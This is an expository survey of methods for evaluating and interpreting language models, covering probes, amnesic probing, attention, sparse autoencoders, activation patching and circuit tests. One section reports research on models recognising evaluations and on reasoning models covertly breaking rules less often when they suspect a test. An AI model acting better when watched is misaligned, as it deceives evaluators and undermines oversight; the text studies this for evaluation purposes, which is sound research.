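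Slips cannot be the whole explanation. A model that makes 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fails an 11-crossing River Crossing puzzle must have a far higher error rate per move on the second. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make the difference another effect of familiarity. Slips also don't explain the loops that Su and colleagues observed, because a player who sees the position after every move can undo a mistake.

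*LEAD* (2026) uses a design that can separate some of these causes. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and has it write both its move and the resulting position. The model has lost track of the pieces if it chooses the right move but writes down the wrong position, and has failed to apply the strategy if it chooses a wrong move from a correct position.

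*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report that accuracy still drops abruptly beyond some level of difficulty in each puzzle, often by more than 50%. Their central hypothesis was that accuracy would decline gradually if a model used general reasoning and abruptly if it matched patterns. But they also give the formula for accumulated errors, which predicts an abrupt decline even for a model that reasons correctly and makes occasional mistakes, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the shape of the curve.

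### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Tests often have a recognisable style, with numbered options, tidy wording and invented companies, that models learn to distinguish from ordinary requests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. The best models distinguished the two much better than chance, though not as well as people did.

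This matters most for hypotheses about conduct, such as whether a model follows rules when nobody is checking. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues studied covert rule-breaking by reasoning models that sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the amount of such reasoning and more common when they reduced it. Models may therefore behave better on such a test than in use.

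Researchers can vary whether an item looks like a test and cross this with the factor they are studying. For example, a model might check an invoice that contains an error in the customer's favour. One version presents the invoice as "Question 14" with two lettered answers, and another presents it as an email from a hurried colleague. If the model reports the error in 95% of the test-like versions and 70% of the emails, the test-like version gives a poor estimate of what happens at work. But the email may just be harder to read, so the researcher also includes invoices with an error in the company's favour, for which a model has no obvious reason to behave better in a test. If the gap is the same for both kinds of error, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

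Where privacy rules allow it, researchers can also build items from real requests and check whether the model behaves the same way on them as on the invented ones. Reading the model's written reasoning can reveal that it has noticed a test, but finding no mention of one doesn't rule this out, because a model can respond to the signs of a test without writing that it has noticed them.

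## Testing whether a model uses the information it contains

Researchers can also search a model's internal states for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. In a hypothetical example, a small classifier reads a model's activations and correctly distinguishes test items from real requests 95% of the time. The activations must contain information that separates the two, but the model may not act on it. Test items and real requests are worded differently, and the activations would reflect the wording even if the model behaved the same way on both.

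Researchers say that a model encodes a property if a classifier can recover the property from the model's internal states, and that it uses the property if its output depends on the property. The two claims need different experiments, though people often take evidence of encoding as evidence of use.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a model encodes parts of speech, such as noun and verb. She takes sentences in which linguists have labelled every word, runs them through the model, and saves the list of numbers that the layer computes for each word. She then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each word's label from its list, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Finally, she scores the probe on sentences left out of its training.

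The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(A\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of numbers for one word, and training sets the weights $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$. A larger probe adds one or more layers of its own between $\mathbf{h}$ and the answer, which lets it learn more complicated relations. The score means little until she compares it with a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

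### Whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A high score may also reflect the probe's own learning. If the activations identify each word, a probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the layer contains nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each distinct word a tag drawn at random from the 45 real part-of-speech tags. A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these tags, so a probe can predict them only by learning which tag goes with each word.

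They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, then subtracted the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real tags. They called the difference selectivity. They took the internal states from ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
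| One added layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One added layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 units can also memorise nearly all the random ones. Its accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe was slightly more accurate under random rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

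Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model, such as which layer better represents parts of speech. Probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the linear probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang think the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from making the word's identity easier to read.

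*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task only memorises. The control task therefore leaves out the part of the real task that depends on context.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe was a trained prompt that made the language model itself produce the tags. The probe got 74.5% of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due entirely to the probe. A random tag depends only on the word, and the activations identify the word, so the score depends partly on the activations too.

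Selectivity is therefore a useful check for memorising but a poor measure of how well a layer encodes a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, treats low selectivity as inconclusive because we cannot tell whether the probe found the property or something correlated with it.

The control has to match any cue the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied the internal states that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute while they reason in writing. Inserting some of these states into a run without written reasoning makes the model answer correctly. The study tested whether a probe could predict which states have this effect. States from early in the reasoning have it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

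The study therefore shuffled the labels "succeeds" and "fails" among states from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. These probes could still learn that early states succeed more often, but nothing else about success. The score was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, so the states encoded more than their position.

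### Properties that a model encodes without needing them

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that the model needs the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training models on data where a property could not help. From MNLI, the entailment dataset, they kept only the pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. Because tense never varied, it could not help separate entailment from contradiction. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on an equal number of ordinary MNLI pairs. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each model.

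In one type of model, the probe recovered tense 82.8% of the time when the model had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained ordinarily. Guessing would give 50%. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not have succeeded by memorising verbs. The model trained on past-tense pairs also did as well as the other on past-tense entailment items, as we would expect if tense did not help with those items. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

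Much of the information about tense came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the model's input. Researchers commonly reused embeddings from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the embeddings from random numbers instead, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe on a finished model may therefore detect information from an earlier stage of training. But models with embeddings trained from scratch still encoded properties that they did not need. In an artificial task, models encoded a property well above chance even when it appeared in the data as random noise.

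The filtering was imperfect. An automatic parser labeled the tense and matched the standard labels only about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The models also predate transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Even so, one clear case of a model encoding a property it doesn't need is enough to refute the general rule that models use the information they encode.

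### Removing a property and measuring the effect

A more direct test of use is to remove the property from the internal states and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They began with an ordinary linear probe. For a property with two values, such a probe reads one direction in the space of internal states, given by its weights $\mathbf{w}$. Projection removes whatever lies along that direction:

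$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

If a state is (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number, projection leaves (0, 4). That probe can no longer detect the property, but a new one might find it along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes and projecting until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to the part of BERT that predicts words.

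Removing directions can also destroy unrelated information, so Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions as a control. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
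|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest evidence that the model uses a property is for parts of speech. With 12 labels, removing this property lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than five. A probe could identify phrase boundaries far better than the baseline, but removing that information did not lower the model's accuracy.

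Elazar and colleagues also concluded that grammatical relations matter for predicting words, but their evidence for this is weak. Each BERT state has 768 dimensions, and they removed 738 to erase the grammatical information, which left only 30. Removing as many random directions cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, and removing the grammatical information lowered it by only about five points more. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases. By their own rule, if removing random directions does equal damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the information.

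Removing one property may also remove others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose above its original level for four of the six properties and came within two points of it for parts of speech with 45 labels, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations. This makes it more likely that losing the label caused the drop in accuracy. But the retrained layer had information that the original lacked. That information alone raised accuracy by three to four points, and it may also have made up for other losses.

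BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. Removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. However, Elazar and colleagues altered only the states just before the prediction, and they suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers. A linear method may also leave behind information that later layers can read nonlinearly.

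They found almost no relation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance (a rank correlation of 0.085). With only six properties, they could have missed even a strong relation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because they show directly that a probe can detect a property even when removing it doesn't detectably hurt the model's performance.

Removing fewer directions would destroy less unrelated information, and so give a better test of whether BERT uses grammatical relations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two replacements for the repeated projections. One of them, mean projection, removes the directions along which the average states of the groups differ. With 41 grammatical relations, there can be at most 40 such directions, compared with the 738 that Elazar and colleagues removed.

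### A narrower claim about attention

Attention weights set how much a model draws on each part of its input, so they seem to make probes unnecessary. Researchers used to display these weights by colouring the words of the input, with the darkest words supposedly responsible for the model's decision. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether they were, using text classifiers that predated the widespread use of transformers. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted the star rating of a review.

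In most of these classifiers, an encoder first computes a state for each word or sentence, mixing in information from its neighbours. The attention layer gives each state $\mathbf{h}_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The layer then combines the states into one summary of the document,

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i \mathbf{h}_i,$$

and a final layer chooses the class from this summary.

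The claim that attention explains a model's decision is too vague to test. Serrano and Smith narrowed it to a claim about the attention layer: an input with a higher weight matters more to the model's output than one with a lower weight. They regarded this as the lowest standard that attention should meet, and it ignores everything that happens before the attention layer. The claim is about the layer's inputs rather than the original words because the encoder has already mixed information from different words, so a high weight on the state for "film" might be due to "boring" next to it.

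The researchers measured an input's importance by deleting it, which meant setting its weight to zero and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first input leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the summary would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training, and the model might react to the unusual size instead of the missing content.

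Deleting a single input provided little information. In classifiers with attention over sentences, deleting the sentence with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random sentence. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither deletion changed the decision, probably because several sentences supported the same class.

They therefore deleted inputs in order of attention, starting with the highest, until the decision changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few deletions. The ideal comparison would be the smallest set of inputs whose removal changes the decision, but 100 words have more than $10^{30}$ possible subsets, which is too many to test. They instead compared the attention ranking with a random ranking, a ranking by gradient, and a ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. The gradient measures how fast the probability of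 the chosen class rises as an input's attention weight increases.

Suppose a model's decision changes only once the top five inputs ranked by attention are deleted, but changes after deletion of just the top two ranked by gradient. The attention ranking has then failed to put the most important inputs first, even if the gradient ranking isn't the best possible either. Serrano and Smith could therefore identify failures in attention rankings without knowing the true order of importance.

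The attention ranking often did better than the random ranking but worse than the gradient ranking. In 10 of the 16 classifiers with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than the attention ranking for over half of the test documents. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Serrano and Smith also measured how much of the total attention they had deleted, to check whether the rankings differed only among inputs with tiny weights, and the differences were still substantial.

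In classifiers without an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer deletions, and attention generally ranked inputs about as well as gradients did. The recurrent encoders, which read the whole text in sequence, seemed to spread the evidence over many states.

The test favours gradients in one respect, because gradients and deletions both measure effects on the chosen class, while attention weights might mark evidence for any class. Serrano acknowledges this in her dissertation and notes that the method suits tasks with few possible answers. If a model chooses among thousands of words, almost any deletion might change its choice.

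### What "explanation" meant in the dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used similar classifiers and question-answering models to test the stronger claim that attention shows which words in the original text were responsible for the output. If it does, they expected the attention weights to agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights to produce a different prediction.

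For the first test, they ranked words by attention and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 with a recurrent encoder, so the rankings agreed on the order of about two thirds of word pairs. With a simple encoder that handled each word separately, tau averaged about 0.65. Like Serrano and Smith, they suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the lower agreement.

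For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and searched for different attention weights that hardly changed its output. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction. They found such weights for many texts, but not for the hospital notes of patients with diabetes when the task was to detect the disease. In those notes, a few telling words seemed to determine the prediction.

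In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. They also objected that a model's attention weights can't be set freely, because a trained component computes them from the text. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements.

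If a model does almost as well without learned attention weights, altering them shows little about whether they explain anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that this was the case in some tasks. When they gave every state equal weight, a classifier of news articles scored 0.960 on the F1 scale, on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.964 with learned attention. They also trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies by chance, and for some texts it varied a great deal.

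To meet their own objection, they trained complete models to imitate an original model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b),$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions of the new model $a$ and the original model $b$, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to push the weights apart. On film reviews, one such model matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902) with clearly different attention. The weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found, but models with very different attention could still make nearly the same predictions.

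*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that a model trained to copy another model's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to learn the same patterns and attend to similar words. If so, this method makes alternative attention patterns harder to find, and the ones Wiegreffe and Pinter did find are stronger evidence against treating attention as the unique explanation.

In a further test, they used attention weights as fixed guides for a simple model that looked at each word without its context. On film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore carried information about which words matter for the task. But the test doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, because a list of emotional words written by a person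 might also help the simple model.

The two papers mostly tested different claims. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, which they thought had to rule out very different alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this requirement makes sense for a strict account of how inputs lead to outputs, and that their own results should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true account. But they thought it was the wrong requirement if an explanation only has to be plausible, which people would have to rate. Jain and Wallace conceded that a decision might have several valid explanations. The experiments are compatible, and they give little support to the old practice of explaining a decision by the words highlighted for high attention.

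Serrano reports that later studies of transformers also had mixed results. A transformer has many attention components in many layers, so researchers first have to decide which to examine. Many of these studies therefore describe general patterns in the weights without linking them closely to particular outputs.

### Sparse autoencoder features in current models

For large language models, researchers now often read internal states with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It turns each list of activations into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. Training also keeps most features at zero for any given input. In a common version, it minimises

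$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original list, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ the rebuilt one, and $f_j$ the features. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and might call one "refusal" if it responds to requests that the model declines.

A probe needs labels chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But like a probe, a feature labeled "refusal" may show that the model's states contain something related to refusal, not that the model refuses because of it.

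*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. One common error it lists is treating the fact that a concept can be read from a network as evidence that the network computes it. It also cites Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders produce apparently meaningful features even from transformers with random weights. Some recent models do part of their reasoning in internal states instead of text, and researchers have proposed accounts of how these hidden steps shape the answers. The paper cites 2026 work that found these steps often did not cause the answers.

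Features can also stop working on new kinds of text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a 2024 result from Kissane and colleagues, who found a refusal feature using chat conversations. The feature did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to generalise.

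*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives a toy example of a neuron that can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose that in the texts used to study a translation model, all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. A neuron that is active on exactly these texts could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model may be choosing a masculine translation because of the profession, which would be a bias. If it represents "male", there may be no bias. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors and male nurses, but not by adding more texts of the same kind.

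Simple baselines help show what a feature responds to. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that identifies harmful requests with 90% accuracy. She trains a linear probe on the same activations, and a second classifier using only which words each request contains. If the word-based classifier also reaches 90%, the feature may be responding to words such as "bomb". To check, she writes harmless requests that contain these words and harmful ones that avoid them. If the feature falls to 55% on the new requests and the linear probe stays at 85%, the model encodes harmfulness but the feature is a poor measure of it. Neither score shows whether the model uses this information when it refuses.

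Some evidence suggests that models use certain features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on programming data. Strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on tasks that required regular expressions. But such changes are not reliable in general. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which adjusting a model's activations towards a concept had effects that varied widely between inputs, and sometimes failed or had unintended effects.

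## Testing a claimed mechanism by intervening inside the model

Strengthening a feature or erasing a property can show that something in a layer affects the output. To describe a mechanism, researchers also have to specify which components perform each step and how they pass on the result, for example "this attention head finds the person who receives the apple, and later components turn that into the answer". They test such a claim by changing the state of the named component and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

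### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one that the model computed on another input. A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI), where a model has to name the person who receives something:

- Original: When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to
- Altered: When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to

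The right answer is "Mary" for the original sentence and "John" for the altered one. The two sentences have the same length and differ in one word, so every state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a score called a logit. The logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The numbers below are invented.

1. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves its internal states. The logit difference is 4.0.
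2. She runs it on the altered sentence. The difference is −2.0, so the model now prefers "John".
3. She runs the altered sentence again, but replaces the state of one attention head at the last word with the saved one. The model computes everything after that as usual. The difference is now 2.5.

The patch has restored

$$\frac{2.5 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 75\%$$

of the effect. The head's state therefore carries information that distinguishes the two sentences, in a form that later components can use. Another head might restore 60% by itself, because the shares need not add up to 100% when components depend on one another. The researcher repeats the experiment on many pairs of names before she makes any claim about the task.

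She can also patch the other way, from the altered sentence into the original. The two directions can give opposite results, as in this invented case with two heads, A and B.

| How the right answer depends on the heads | A's original state put into the altered run | A's altered state put into the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Restores the answer | Changes nothing, because B still works |
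| Both heads are needed | Changes nothing, because B still has its altered state | Destroys the answer |

Patching a component's original state into the altered run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching its altered state into the original run tests whether it is necessary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support earlier advice by Heimersheim and Nanda to run both tests, since researchers often run only the first and then call the component "the mechanism".

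The replacement value also affects the result. Setting a state to zero is simple, but later components may fail only because their input is so unusual. Serrano and Smith avoided a similar problem by rescaling attention weights. Using a state from a matching sentence is more realistic, but it reveals only the effects of what differs between the sentences. Both sentences above should be completed with a name, so a head that makes the model predict a name instead of "the" would have nearly the same state in both. Patching that head would change almost nothing, even if the model could not do the task without it.

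### Circuits and the tests they should pass

Most tasks involve more than one component. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treat attention heads and MLPs as the components. An MLP is the part of a layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. To run a circuit on its own, they keep its connections and patch all the others with replacement values.

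In one task, the model receives "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue it with a number above 73. The replacement values come from running the model on the same sentence with 1901 instead of 1973, so that almost any two-digit ending is valid.

Researchers usually report how closely the circuit's score matches the full model's. "Interpretability in the Wild" reported a gap of 0.2 for its circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Shi and colleagues objected that nobody could judge this gap without a point of comparison, and they proposed three strict tests.

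| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of items | The circuit does not match the model |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | The rest of the model still has information relevant to the task |
| Minimality | Removing a connection from the circuit does more than removing an irrelevant one, in over 90% of comparisons | The circuit has an unnecessary connection |

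To get examples of irrelevant connections for the minimality test, they added a random path to the circuit, assumed it did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing one of the new connections. They repeated this at least 1,000 times for each circuit and corrected for testing many connections.

They tested six circuits. Two were in small models built by hand from a program, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

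| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (built by hand) | Reverse a short sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion (built by hand) | Compute the share of x's so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a repeated pattern: "Dursley ... Durs" → "ley" | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in a program's documentation | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |
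| IOI | Name the recipient | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Give a later year | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |

Each percentage is the share of items on which the circuit outscored the full model. The hand-built circuits always tie with their models, so the equivalence test could not be run on them, and they pass by design. The Docstring result is unclear because the circuit is minimal according to the paper's main text, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections stood out from irrelevant ones. The caption of the paper's results table also has the directions reversed. A tick in the table means that the null hypothesis was not rejected, which is a pass.

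All three null hypotheses assume that the circuit is right, so a wrong circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of items, far below the equivalence test's lower limit of 40%. A circuit with that true rate would pass about 73% of the time if it were tested on only ten items. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit passed the independence test on only 40 sequences, so that result deserves some caution. A safer design would assume that the circuit is wrong and require enough data to show that its score falls within a chosen margin of the model's.

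The comparison with random circuits requires evidence in the candidate circuit's favor. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is closer to the full model than a random circuit less than 90% of the time, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain how closely any of the four matched the model, though each failed at least one strict test.

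Surprisingly, knocking out only the IOI or greater-than circuit by patching its connections did more damage than patching every connection in the model. This happened when the replacement values came from altered sentences but not when they were zeros, so Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit. They could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

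### Backup pathways and pathways that the model does not use

A component can matter in normal use and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it, because later components in language models sometimes make up for the missing one, as McGrath and colleagues found in 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head contributes 3 points of a logit difference of 4.0. When researchers switch it off, a later head that is normally inactive adds 2.5 points, so the difference falls only to 3.5. If they also hold the later head at its usual state, the difference falls to 1.0. A small effect from a single removal is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a component.

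A patch can also change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that replace only part of a state. Many researchers think that models store a property along one direction in the space of activations, so they patch only along that direction. If $\mathbf{h}_A$ and $\mathbf{h}_B$ are a component's states on two inputs and $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length one, patching from A into B gives

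$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_B + (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_A - \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}_B)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

In an invented example, each state has two numbers. The first differs between the inputs, but no later component reads it. The second can affect the answer but is zero on both inputs. Let $\mathbf{h}_A = (4, 0)$ and $\mathbf{h}_B = (-4, 0)$, and let $\mathbf{v}$ have two equal components. The formula gives $\mathbf{h}' = (0, 4)$. The second number is now 4, a value neither input produced, and the answer changes. Patching the whole state gives $(4, 0)$ and does not change the answer.

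Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to GPT-2 small. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect on the output. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it found a direction in an MLP that seemed to store the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites their finding that patching along the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while the figure for patching the whole MLP was −8%.

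Comparing a partial patch with a whole one is therefore a useful check, but it is not conclusive. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that they consider genuine, after further experiments on how the model uses it. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that patching this direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

The suspicious MLP might really store the position, in two parts whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs, but they find it implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation found by DAS still lets people predict and control the model. This is a good defence if control is the aim, but it doesn't support the claim that the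 model normally keeps the name's position in that MLP.

The same effect may explain an earlier finding that a small change to one layer's weights can change a fact the model states, even when the fact does not seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a pathway the model does not normally use, so its success does not show where the fact was stored.

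### Many explanations that fit one network

Even without backup or unused pathways, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well, which is called non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms always give the right answer, but they compute different intermediate values.

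The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues ran each possible circuit in isolation and found 85 that reproduced the network's output perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and intervened on the network to find places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. This gave 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

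As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so few cases can rule out an explanation. Language tasks have far more inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but language models also have far more parts, so there are more possible explanations to begin with. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They concede that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large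 models should show why.

Two explanations of a neural network that fit every test so far may predict different results for the next intervention, so someone who relies on one of them to predict the model's behaviour may have chosen the wrong one. Defenders of current methods can say that a unique explanation is unnecessary, and Méloux and colleagues themselves mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics which posit different entities. But those formulations make identical predictions, so choosing between them carries no such risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even people who believe that each network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out.

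### Causal abstraction with maps that are too flexible

Causal abstraction tests a claim about a whole algorithm. For IOI, the algorithm might use one intermediate variable to record whether the person who acts is the first or the second name in the sentence, then answer with the other name. The researcher proposes a map between this variable and some part of the network's states. She then sets the variable to its value for a second sentence, replaces the mapped states with those the network produces for that sentence, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of such swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

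Researchers usually allow only linear maps, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, and under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's state preserves all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

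Under these two assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the whole input from the state, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce a new state that makes the network give that answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, though the network itself may not.

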